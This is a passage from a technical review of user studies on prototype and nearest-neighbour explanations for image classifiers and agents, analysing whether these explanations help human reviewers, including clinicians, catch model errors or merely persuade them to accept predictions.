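The same thing could happen with ProtoPNet. When it makes a mistake, its total evidence for the wrong species exceeds its total for the right one, so the wrong species will often come with the more convincing matches. Participants who choose by resemblance would then choose wrongly, and might do worse than 25%. The missing experiment would be cheap, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a four-way Grad-CAM study with 50 people and have published their code.

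### What the acceptance rates mean for 1,000 cases

Acceptance rates are hard to interpret alone, because the benefit of a review also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 85% of 1,000 cases and a reviewer accepts its predictions at the rates HIVE found for ProtoPNet.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 622 | 228 | 850 |
| Wrong predictions | 80 | 70 | 150 |
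| Total | 702 | 298 | 1,000 |

The reviewer accepts 80 of the 150 wrong predictions and rejects 228 correct ones. Of the 702 accepted predictions, 622 are correct, an accuracy of 88.6%, which is 3.6 percentage points higher than without review.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 298 rejected cases. The model was right in 228 of them (77%), so a reviewer who replaces each rejected prediction with their own answer has to be right in more than 77% of these cases to improve the overall result. An amateur choosing among 200 bird species would fall far short of that, and the person and model together would do worse than the model alone.

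If the rejected cases go to an expert who never makes a mistake, overall accuracy rises to 92.0%. Part of this gain doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill. Sending 298 randomly chosen cases to the expert would catch about 45 errors and bring accuracy to 89.5%. The reviewer catches 70, so the reviewer's judgement accounts for about 25 of the errors caught, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Review of this quality becomes less efficient as the model improves. At 85% accuracy, the reviewer rejects about three correct predictions for every error caught. At 95%, the reviewer would catch 23 of the 50 errors and reject 255 correct predictions, or about 11 for each error caught.

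With 50 participants who differed so widely, the true acceptance rate for wrong predictions could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%, or 65 to 95 accepted errors. The participants were also amateurs who saw as many wrong predictions as correct ones. A reviewer who sees one error in every seven cases may become less vigilant and accept more predictions, both wrong and correct. A trained reviewer who knows the subject might do much better.

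### Persuasion and the missing control group

Kim and colleagues interpret their results as confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction even when it is wrong. HIVE had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused this belief.

Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote why they had no group that saw predictions without explanations. Because they hid the species names, such a group would have had nothing to go on, so they compared the results with chance instead. This is a good reason not to use the group to measure skill, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because it would have shown how often people accept predictions by default. If people who saw only a photograph and the words "predicted class: 57" accepted the prediction 63% of the time, as ProtoPNet's participants did, there would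 be no need to assume that ProtoPNet's explanations had persuaded anyone.

Acceptance rates in HIVE suggest that such a habit explains at least part of the result. Averaged over correct and wrong predictions, the rate was 63% with ProtoPNet, 64% with ProtoTree, 67% with BagNet and 70% with Grad-CAM. The four displays look very different, but their rates are within seven points of one another. A general tendency to accept predictions would produce this pattern, as would four equally persuasive displays, though the second explanation seems less likely.

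The same ProtoPNet results could therefore mean quite different things. The table gives three invented outcomes for a group without explanations.

| Correct accepted, no explanation | Wrong accepted, no explanation | What ProtoPNet's 73% and 54% would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | People accept more of everything and distinguish no better, so the prototypes persuade |
| 73% | 54% | The prototypes have no effect on decisions |
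| 75% | 70% | People accept far fewer wrong predictions, so the prototypes inform |

An experiment to tell these outcomes apart would randomly assign reviewers to at least four groups and give them all the same cases.

1. The first group classifies the cases without any help from the model. This is necessary for measuring over-reliance, which includes giving up one's own better judgement.
2. The second sees the model's prediction without an explanation.
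3. The third sees the prediction with the real prototype explanation.
4. The fourth sees the prediction with a placebo, an explanation that has the same layout but shows random patches of the predicted species and rectangles in random places.

Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the explanation. If acceptance of correct and wrong predictions rises equally, the explanation has only made people more willing to agree. If the difference between the two rates grows, it has helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If random patches raise acceptance in the placebo group as much as real prototypes do, people are responding to how the display looks rather than to the content of the explanation.

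To form their own judgement, the reviewers in such an experiment would need some knowledge of the subject and would need to see the class names. Birdwatchers would suit CUB-200. The share of wrong predictions should be close to the model's real error rate, and the reviewers should know that rate, as they would at work.

The experiment would also have to be larger than HIVE. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs roughly

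n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

participants. With HIVE's standard deviation of 36 points and a difference of 10 points in the acceptance of wrong predictions, n comes to about 200 per group, four times the size of HIVE's groups. Showing each person more than five wrong predictions would reduce the number somewhat, because it makes each person's rate more precise.

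### What people would give up for an explanation

At the end of each study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had just used. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

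Participants varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of about 8 to 10 points. Some wrote that they did not need to know how a model works and would switch for a one-point gain. Others wrote that without an explanation they could not check the model when it was wrong.

Most participants had little success checking the model with an explanation. In the study where they accepted or rejected ProtoPNet's predictions, they wanted a model without explanations to be 9.4 points more accurate than one with them for high-risk uses. ProtoPNet was 79.9% accurate. At HIVE's acceptance rates, people would accept about 70% of its predictions, and 84.4% of those would be correct, a gain of 4.5 points. People may want explanations for other reasons, such as learning about birds or having grounds to contest a decision.

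Kim and colleagues also told participants their results before asking the question about accuracy. On average, participants rated their understanding of the model at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their score, and several wrote that they had expected to do better. They still valued explanations highly. If a hospital asks its staff whether they find prototype explanations helpful, they will probably say yes, whether or not the explanations help anyone catch errors.

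### Prototypes for agents

The more encouraging evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, such as steering a simulated car. Someone who supervises an agent needs to anticipate when it will fail.

An early method, *ProtoX* (2022), sorts a trained agent's behaviour into scenarios and represents each by one typical state, such as a single frame of a video game. These prototypes describe the agent's behaviour but are not used in its decisions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which uses prototypes to make the decision. A PW-Net keeps the part of the agent that turns the current state into a vector but replaces the final step. It compares the vector with stored examples of each action, such as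 a typical moment for braking, and computes the action from the similarity scores, using ProtoPNet's formula and weights that the developers set by hand. In the paper's user study, people with PW-Nets matched their trust to the agent's abilities better and did better at the task than people with standard explanations or none.

PW-Net relied on people to choose the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice. They recorded a trained agent's behavior, trained a small network to group the recorded states by action, and used the real state nearest to each group's learned reference point as the single prototype for that action. This last step resembles projection in ProtoPNet. In a car-racing game, the resulting agent earned an average reward of 220.9, compared with 219.6 for the original agent,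 so the prototypes did not make it drive worse.

Vamshi and Yang then tested the prototypes on two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the standard game and failed in the ten from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles.

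The two groups gave similar ratings for the familiar scenes. For the unfamiliar ones, the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to the truth. The prototypes did not increase people's confidence overall. If they had merely persuaded people to trust the car, ratings should have risen for every scene, including those where it failed.

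This study has the control group that HIVE lacked, but its evidence is thin. Vamshi and Yang describe the ratings in words and charts, without reporting averages or significance tests in the text. With groups of 25, a study can reliably detect only large differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more.

The choice of scenes is a bigger problem. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so a participant could get everything right by distrusting whatever looked new. The prototypes may have helped simply by showing what ordinary driving in the game looks like, which made the red obstacles stand out. That would still be useful to a supervisor, since many failures happen in unfamiliar conditions. But it would not mean that people understood how the agent decides, and a few random frames from the standard game might have worked as well. Testing this would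 require unfamiliar scenes in which the car drives safely, familiar scenes in which it fails, and a group that sees random frames.

The control group's wording may also have contributed. Telling people that a car has learned from millions of simulations could well make it sound safe. If the prototype group did not read the same sentence, part of the difference between the groups may come from the wording rather than the prototypes.

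Despite these weaknesses, there is a plausible reason why prototypes might work better in the driving study than in HIVE. ProtoPNet shows the training patches that best support each prediction, so even a wrong prediction comes with the most favourable patches available. Participants in the driving study saw prototypes that described the agent in general, with no evidence that it would handle the particular scene. They had to compare the scene with the prototypes themselves, and a poor resemblance was a sign that the agent might fail. No study has yet compared the two kinds of display on the same task.

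Developers continue to build prototypes into agents. *This State Looks Like That* (2026) introduces the latest design, ProtoSAC, which gives each prototype its own range of actions and blends these according to how closely the current state resembles each prototype. The paper's abstract reports that the agent performs as well as the standard version and describes it as more interpretable, but mentions no test with people.

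Kenny and Shah have moved from prototypes to named concepts and from games to real cars. Their newer method, CW-Net, makes a self-driving car's planning software base its decisions on concepts such as "close to cyclist" and shows these concepts to the driver. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (September 2026), the explanations helped a safety driver on a private test track predict what the car would do in surprising situations, and helped online participants who watched situations recorded in Las Vegas predict its behaviour better.

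In one case on the test track, the car always stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. The explanations showed that the planning software had not, and that it had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency brake engaged. A reviewer who judged the car by its actions would have approved every stop. Once the driver knew why the car was stopping, they could slow down or take over sooner. However, nobody has yet established whether such explanations reduce crashes, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

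## Choosing which past examples to show the reviewer

Most systems that explain a prediction with past cases show the nearest neighbours from the predicted class. These examples can only support the prediction, because the reviewer never sees examples from other classes.

Suppose a classifier labels an elegant tern "Caspian tern". The software then searches its 30 or so training photographs of Caspian terns and shows the reviewer the five that most resemble the new bird. These will look convincing because the two seabirds look alike, which is probably also why the classifier confused them. The reviewer doesn't see any photographs of elegant terns, even though one might resemble the new bird more closely. With examples from only the predicted class, the reviewer can notice an error only when even the closest example looks wrong, which seldom happens when the classes are similar.

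The problem remains even if the model bases its predictions on the nearest training examples. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds, say, the 20 training images closest to the new one and predicts the most common class among them. If "Caspian tern" wins by 11 votes to 9, showing the reviewer five of the Caspian terns will make the vote look unanimous.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar digits

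*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested whether showing people the nearest training images makes a model's errors look more acceptable. In two experiments with 349 people in total, participants saw handwritten digits with a network's classification and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. One group also saw the three nearest training images, while the other saw three unrelated labelled digits, so both groups had similar screens. This control is close to a placebo explanation, which HIVE did not include.

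People who saw the neighbours rated the network's errors as slightly more correct (1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second). Neighbours made no reliable difference to ratings of correct classifications or to trust in the system as a whole. Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same effect on errors in an earlier study.

The shift is only about a third of a standard deviation, and on average people still considered the errors wrong. The shift may not be a mistake, because when the network classifies a 6 as a 0 and the neighbours are zeros that look like sixes, a viewer learns that the network's answer was consistent with its training data. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject anything, so the ratings cannot show that neighbours would have led them to approve an error.

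Everyone in these experiments could read the digits without help. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) repeated the task with 96 English speakers, using familiar Arabic numerals and numerals from Kannada, an Indian script. Everyone saw both sets, always with three neighbours. Counting only the network's errors that people rated as clearly right or clearly wrong, they recognised 77% as errors with the familiar numerals but only 43% with Kannada. They recognised nearly all the correct classifications of familiar numerals and 90% of those in Kannada.

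People also rated the neighbours as slightly more helpful for errors in Kannada than for errors in familiar numerals (3.71 against 3.49 out of 5), although they missed far more of the Kannada errors. Someone who cannot tell which variations of a symbol are normal gets little help from three similar-looking symbols, but may still feel helped. Ford and Keane conclude that examples help people judge correct classifications of unfamiliar material but not errors. Their experiment cannot establish either point, because no group worked without neighbours.

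### Bird predictions with and without neighbours

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) included a group that saw predictions without explanations. About 60 people tested each type of explanation on bird photographs from CUB-200, each accepting or rejecting 30 predictions. Half of the sampled predictions were wrong. Before every decision, all participants, including those without explanations, saw six photographs of the predicted species to compare with the bird.

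One group saw up to five nearest neighbours from the predicted species. Four more groups used two classifiers, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, which compare images by their parts. Both start from the 50 training images nearest to the new photograph, divide each image into 49 patches, and re-rank the 50 by their five best-matching pairs of patches. The prediction is the most common species among the new top 20. Some participants saw neighbours with boxes marking the five matching patches, and others saw them without boxes.

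| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 92.7% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 92.9% | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% | 67.6% |

Several of the acceptance rates in the table follow from the reported totals and the even split between correct and wrong predictions. In this experiment, people shown nearest neighbours accepted 81.5% of all bird predictions and 66.8% of the wrong ones. A later paper, *PCNN*, mistakenly cites 81.5% as the rate for wrong predictions.

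Compared with no explanation, showing nearest neighbours increased acceptance of correct predictions by about 6 points and of wrong ones by 8. People agreed more often but were no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, as one would expect if the neighbours made predictions more convincing without helping people judge them. The comparison is imperfect because each classifier came with its own photographs and mistakes, and some of the neighbour group's errors may have been harder to spot. The pair that fooled people most often in this group was a California gull labelled "western gull", with 21 wrong acceptances.

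### Marking the parts that match

The boxes made a clearer difference. CHM-Corr's boxes reduced acceptance of wrong predictions by nearly 15 points and of correct ones by nearly 7, and the share of right decisions rose from 65.7% to 69.7%. EMD-Corr showed a similar pattern, and both improvements were statistically significant. In one case, two classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the error, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

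Nguyen and colleagues suggest that boxes on background or other uninformative patches made people doubt the prediction. The doubt would be reasonable, since the classifiers do rank images by those patches. It would also explain why people shown boxes rejected more correct predictions.

Half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, so rejecting a prediction was right more often than it would be in ordinary use. CHM-Corr classifies 83.3% of CUB-200 test photographs correctly. If people accepted predictions in ordinary use at the same rates as in the experiment, they would make the right decision in about 84% of cases without the boxes and 81% with them. With the boxes, they would catch more errors but also reject more correct predictions.

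The boxes had no significant effect with everyday objects from ImageNet. People without any explanation did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those shown nearest neighbours. Most people can already recognise a tow truck, so seeing five others helps them less and can still mislead them.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the model decided the cases it was confident about and people reviewed only the rest. Averaged across four methods, combined accuracy on ImageNet was about 2 points higher than the model's own. On birds, the average gain was only 0.02 points. The ImageNet figure overstates the benefit, because it counts every correct rejection as a success even though the reviewer has not supplied the right label.

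### Neighbours compared with other explanations

Showing reviewers the nearest training images often works better than showing them another kind of explanation. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared these images with heatmaps on ImageNet and on photographs of dog breeds. Heatmaps were no more effective than the nearest images, and on dog breeds they made people and the model together less accurate than the model alone.

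In that study, neighbours also helped people more than no explanation did, which seems to contradict the ImageNet result of 2022. The earlier experiment is better designed on this point, because it tested several explanations of a single classifier, whereas the later one gave each group a different classifier and different images. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the automatic scores researchers use to rank heatmaps correlated poorly with people's performance, so a display that scores well still needs testing with reviewers.

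*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared examples with feature-based explanations, which show how much each part of the input affected the AI's prediction. Non-experts worked on two tasks, one using census records and the other short biographies. Only the examples improved overall performance, and they supported appropriate reliance better than the feature-based explanations did.

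The study attributes this result to people's intuitions. Examples interfered less than feature-based explanations with people's own sense of the right answer, partly because people did not have to work out how much each feature should count. Examples also gave a strong sign that the model was unreliable, especially when it had misclassified both of the examples shown. Feature-based explanations seldom gave such a warning.

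A review screen can use this by showing the true class and the model's prediction beside each neighbour. The reviewer can then see how well the model handles similar cases, which the pictures alone would not show. For image classifiers, the neighbours should come from labelled images that the developers kept out of training. A network typically classifies almost all of its training images correctly, so its record on them would look excellent even for kinds of images it often gets wrong when they are new.

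User studies like these are slow and expensive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) replaced the participants with 14 multimodal models in adapted versions of five studies, including the one on human intuition. The models' rankings of explanations broadly agreed with people's, though the paper proposes the method as a complement to user tests.

### Neighbours from more than one class

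One alternative is to show the nearest images whatever their class. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, did this with a classifier that decides whether a photograph is about baseball. They asked 149 people to label 60 photographs and predict the classifier's label for each. After the first 20, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which often belonged to the other class.

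In the last block, people with neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 14.3 of 20 photographs on average, compared with 12.8 for people without them. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. People with neighbours therefore barely beat a strategy that requires no understanding of the model. The neighbours helped most when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and tended to mislead when few did.

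Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of people shown neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who weren't. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did.

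This result is worrying for oversight, because a reviewer is useful mainly for having a judgement independent of the model's. Recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the neighbours would be a simple precaution, though the study did not test it. The study also selected photographs whose neighbours were often from the wrong class, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. The method of finding neighbours may have added to the confusion, because it compressed 4,096 numbers per image into a position on a two-dimensional map, where images that are far apart in the original space can end up side by side.

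### One neighbour from each likely class

In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose examples relevant to the decision the reviewer has to make. The classifier ranks the classes by probability. For each of the most likely classes, the software then retrieves the training image closest to the new photograph in latent space. A reviewer deciding whether a bird is a Caspian tern therefore sees the closest Caspian tern image next to the closest images of four rival species.

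If the prediction is wrong, the correct species will usually be among the five. The bird classifier that the method builds on ranked the correct species first for 85.9% of test photographs and in the top five for 97.5%, so the correct species was among the next four in about 82% of its errors. When the correct species is missing, the reviewer can still notice that none of the five birds fits, but has no better candidate to choose.

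Nguyen and colleagues also use the examples to improve the prediction. They train a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two images show the same class. Its training pairs include the nearest images from wrong but likely classes, so it learns to detect small differences between similar species. The software then reranks the likely classes by multiplying each class's original probability by the comparator's score for that class's nearest image. This can correct an error, as the figures for a photograph of a lazuli bunting show.

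| Species | Original probability | Comparator score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The lazuli bunting moves from third place to first. On CUB-200, this step raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% but made the classifier about seven times slower. Changing one of the neighbours can change the prediction, but the neighbours explain only the second ranking. The original probabilities come from an ordinary network that doesn't use the examples, so the method is only partly transparent.

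### Better discrimination or more rejection

In the user study, 60 volunteers from the researchers' institution each judged 30 predictions of bird species. Thirty-three volunteers saw five neighbours from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely species. The first group made the right decision 54.55% of the time, compared with 64.58% for the second.

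| Neighbours shown | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 points |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 points |

People who saw examples of rival species rejected far more predictions, both correct and incorrect. They were also better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates more than doubled.

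The 10-point gain slightly overstates the benefit. The first group was bad at spotting errors, and about 53% of the predictions it judged were wrong, compared with 50% for the second group. If half the predictions had been wrong for both groups, the figures would be 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

Signal detection theory is a standard method for separating how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they say yes, and it can be used to divide this gain into those two parts. Suppose the first group had become stricter, without distinguishing any better, until it accepted 79.8% of correct predictions, as the second group did. It would still have accepted about 60% of the wrong ones, and the share of its decisions that were right would have risen to about 60%. By this estimate, roughly 3 of the 8 points come from rejecting more predictions and 5 from better distinguishing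 correct predictions from wrong ones. The division is approximate because the calculation assumes that people's impressions of correct and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, and it treats each group as a single average person.

The next table shows the effect in ordinary use by applying the two groups' acceptance rates to 1,000 predictions from this model, which is right 88.6% of the time.

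| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 806 | 707 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Errors accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Errors rejected | 25 | 56 |
| Right decisions | 831 | 763 |

Seeing the rival species helps reviewers catch more than twice as many errors, but the number of right decisions falls from 831 to 763. Accepting every prediction without review would give 886 right decisions. At these acceptance rates, PCNN's display leads to more right decisions than the usual display only if the model is wrong more than about 29% of the time.

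Counting right decisions gives missed errors and needless rejections equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. PCNN's display leads to 31 more caught errors and 99 more needless rejections, so it is worth using if a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a needless rejection. That could easily be true in screening for a serious disease, but not in sorting holiday photographs.

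The results look even better for PCNN if an expert checks the rejected cases. About 24% of the rejected predictions are real errors with either display, even though the number of rejections more than doubles, from 105 to 235. One would normally expect this share to fall as reviewers reject more. The choice of display therefore depends largely on how many cases the expert has time to check.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that seeing several candidates could lower people's confidence enough to harm decisions, especially when time is short. One possible compromise, which the study did not test, is to show other species only when their probability is close to the top prediction's. In the bunting example, the display would include the blue grosbeak and the lazuli bunting, while a prediction with a probability of 99% would appear without alternatives. This would avoid many needless doubts but give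 reviewers less help with errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Showing cases that the prototypes represent badly

Examples of rival species show a reviewer what else the new case could be, but a few typical examples of a class leave out its unusual members. *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), an older paper by Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo, proposes a way to address this. The method selects a small set of prototypes that together resemble the whole data set as closely as possible. It then adds criticisms, which are real examples from parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly.

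To find the criticisms, the method computes each image's average similarity to all images in the data set and its average similarity to the prototypes. The prototypes cover an image with averages of 0.30 and 0.28 well, but one with averages of 0.30 and 0.05 belongs to a sizeable group that they miss, so it is a good candidate for a criticism. The method selects for the largest gaps in either direction and for criticisms that differ from one another.

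If a species has red males and brown females, and most of the photographs show males, the prototypes might all be red males. A reviewer who saw only these could reject a correct prediction for a brown female. Adding a brown female as a criticism would show the reviewer that some members of the species are brown.

Criticisms are probably most useful to an auditor, who can check how well the model classifies them and whether they share a feature such as age, camera or hospital. They are less useful for catching a particular error, because the method selects them to describe the data set, not to test one prediction. If the model labelled an elegant tern "Caspian tern", the reviewer might be shown a criticism of a young Caspian tern and would learn more about Caspian terns but nothing about elegant ones.

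## Testing the explanations with clinicians

Unlike most of the amateurs in the bird studies, clinicians can often judge a case without the model, so an explanation can improve their judgement or override it. Few developers of medical prototype models have tested which happens. In their November 2026 survey, Le and colleagues closely analysed 26 studies with part- or case-based explanations and found that only two had tested them on people. One of these, by Huy and colleagues, had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, clinicians made decisions with and without the explanations.

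This count covers only the papers the survey examined, which do not include work on ordinary image retrieval. It also leaves out a separate paper in which six radiologists tested one of the 26 models.

### Estimating fetal age from ultrasound

The only study with clinicians that the survey counted is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025). Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, spread roughly evenly across weeks 13 to 42 of pregnancy. They did this in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its explanation.

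The model is a ProtoPNet that chooses one of 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Because fetuses of neighbouring ages look alike, Nicolson and colleagues let a prototype count towards several ranges instead of one. They also removed small weights, so that the four prototypes shown to the clinicians accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
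|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The prediction reduced the average error by a third. The explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). For this test, Nicolson and colleagues treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test is more sensitive, and the paper reports the ten individual changes needed to calculate one. The paired test gives a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The effect is still not significant, but the study is too small to rule out a useful benefit.

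Confidence rose slightly but significantly at both steps, though the last rise may reflect practice. Trust did not rise, although Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase it. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, a nearly significant increase. By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for such estimates in their own practice.

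### Weight of advice

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and the two can diverge. Even so, most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust used self-reports. Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance, using the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves towards the model's estimate:

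weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates 200 days, sees that the model estimates 220, and changes the answer to 212. The weight of advice is (200 − 212) / (200 − 220), or 0.6, because the clinician has moved 60% of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means the clinician adopted it fully. The value is negative if the clinician moves away from the model's estimate and greater than 1 if the clinician moves past it. Nicolson and colleagues left out cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's, since the two already agreed.

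The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the prediction alone and 0.71 with the explanation, but the difference was not significant. This measure does not show whether following the advice made the clinician's estimate more accurate. In the example, the clinician's error falls from 15 days to 3 if the fetus is really 215 days old, but rises from 2 days to 14 if it is 198 days old. The weight of advice is 0.6 in both cases.

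Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which meant making any move towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, and making no such move when it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of responses with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference. In the last stage, clinicians failed to follow a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

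The definition does not account for how much the clinician changes the estimate. In the example with a true age of 215 days, changing the estimate from 200 to 201 would count as appropriate reliance, although it leaves an error of 14 days. Reporting the weight of advice and the share of appropriate reliance together therefore makes sense.

### Why more deference would have helped

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a clinician who copied every estimate would have done about five days better than the group's average with explanations. More deference to the model would probably have reduced the clinicians' error, even if they became no better at recognising its mistakes. It would also have tended to raise the share of appropriate reliance, because the model was usually more accurate than they were. A clinician's ability to catch the model's errors shows only on images where the model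 did worse than the clinician, and the average errors combine these images with all the others.

The task was also unusual because sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the results with a growth chart. They are not trained to estimate it by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that nobody is an expert at this. The clinicians therefore had good reason to defer to the model, and its predictions may help less in work they know well.

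Finally, everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement in the third stage, or fatigue could have hidden a larger improvement. A control group that saw only the predictions again in the third stage would have shown how much changed without explanations. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* describes another way to deal with order effects. Half of its 36 participants had a search tool for the first four of their eight cases, and the other half had it for the last four.

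### Differences between individual clinicians

The average improvement was 1.4 days, but results varied widely among the ten clinicians. With explanations, six improved by 0.2 to 7.1 days and four got worse by 0.4 to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues describe how often five of the ten agreed with the model.

| Participant number | Agreement, prediction only | Agreement, with explanation | Change in average error |
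|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Participant 0 wrote that the explanations increased their trust, and began to accept nearly every prediction, which made them more accurate. Participant 8 wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, so they stopped revealing them and became less accurate. Both results are consistent with a model that is more accurate than its users. With a worse model, the same reactions could have had the opposite effects. Participant 1 improved as much as participant 0 while still disagreeing with most predictions, so deference does not explain every gain.

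Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error), but Nicolson and colleagues collected these ratings after the third stage. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker predictors. For now, a hospital that wants to know which of its staff do better with explanations would have to measure each person's performance with and without them.

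The written comments suggest why some clinicians struggled. Participant 3 couldn't understand why some explanations referred to completely different ages. This probably happened because the prototypes were shared between age ranges. Participant 5 found that a box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, while the head in the test image was in another position. This clinician also said that the naked eye cannot analyse one of the marked areas, "but maybe the algorithm can".

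### When the model was wrong about lung nodules

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) directly tested explanations of wrong predictions. Their model, Proto-Caps, rates how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant. It bases the rating on features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its margin looks. Each feature has its own prototypes, so when the display shows a nodule with a similar margin, the viewer doesn't have to guess which property the two images share.

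Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years of experience, rated 36 nodules from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). For 12 nodules they saw only the model's rating, for another 12 they also saw its feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. Half of the model's ratings in each set were wrong.

The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with the prototypes than with the rating alone, while feature scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong ratings also tended to rise as the display showed more explanation. Laypeople similarly often accepted wrong bird predictions, but this study included a comparison without explanations, which makes persuasion by the explanations a more plausible cause here.

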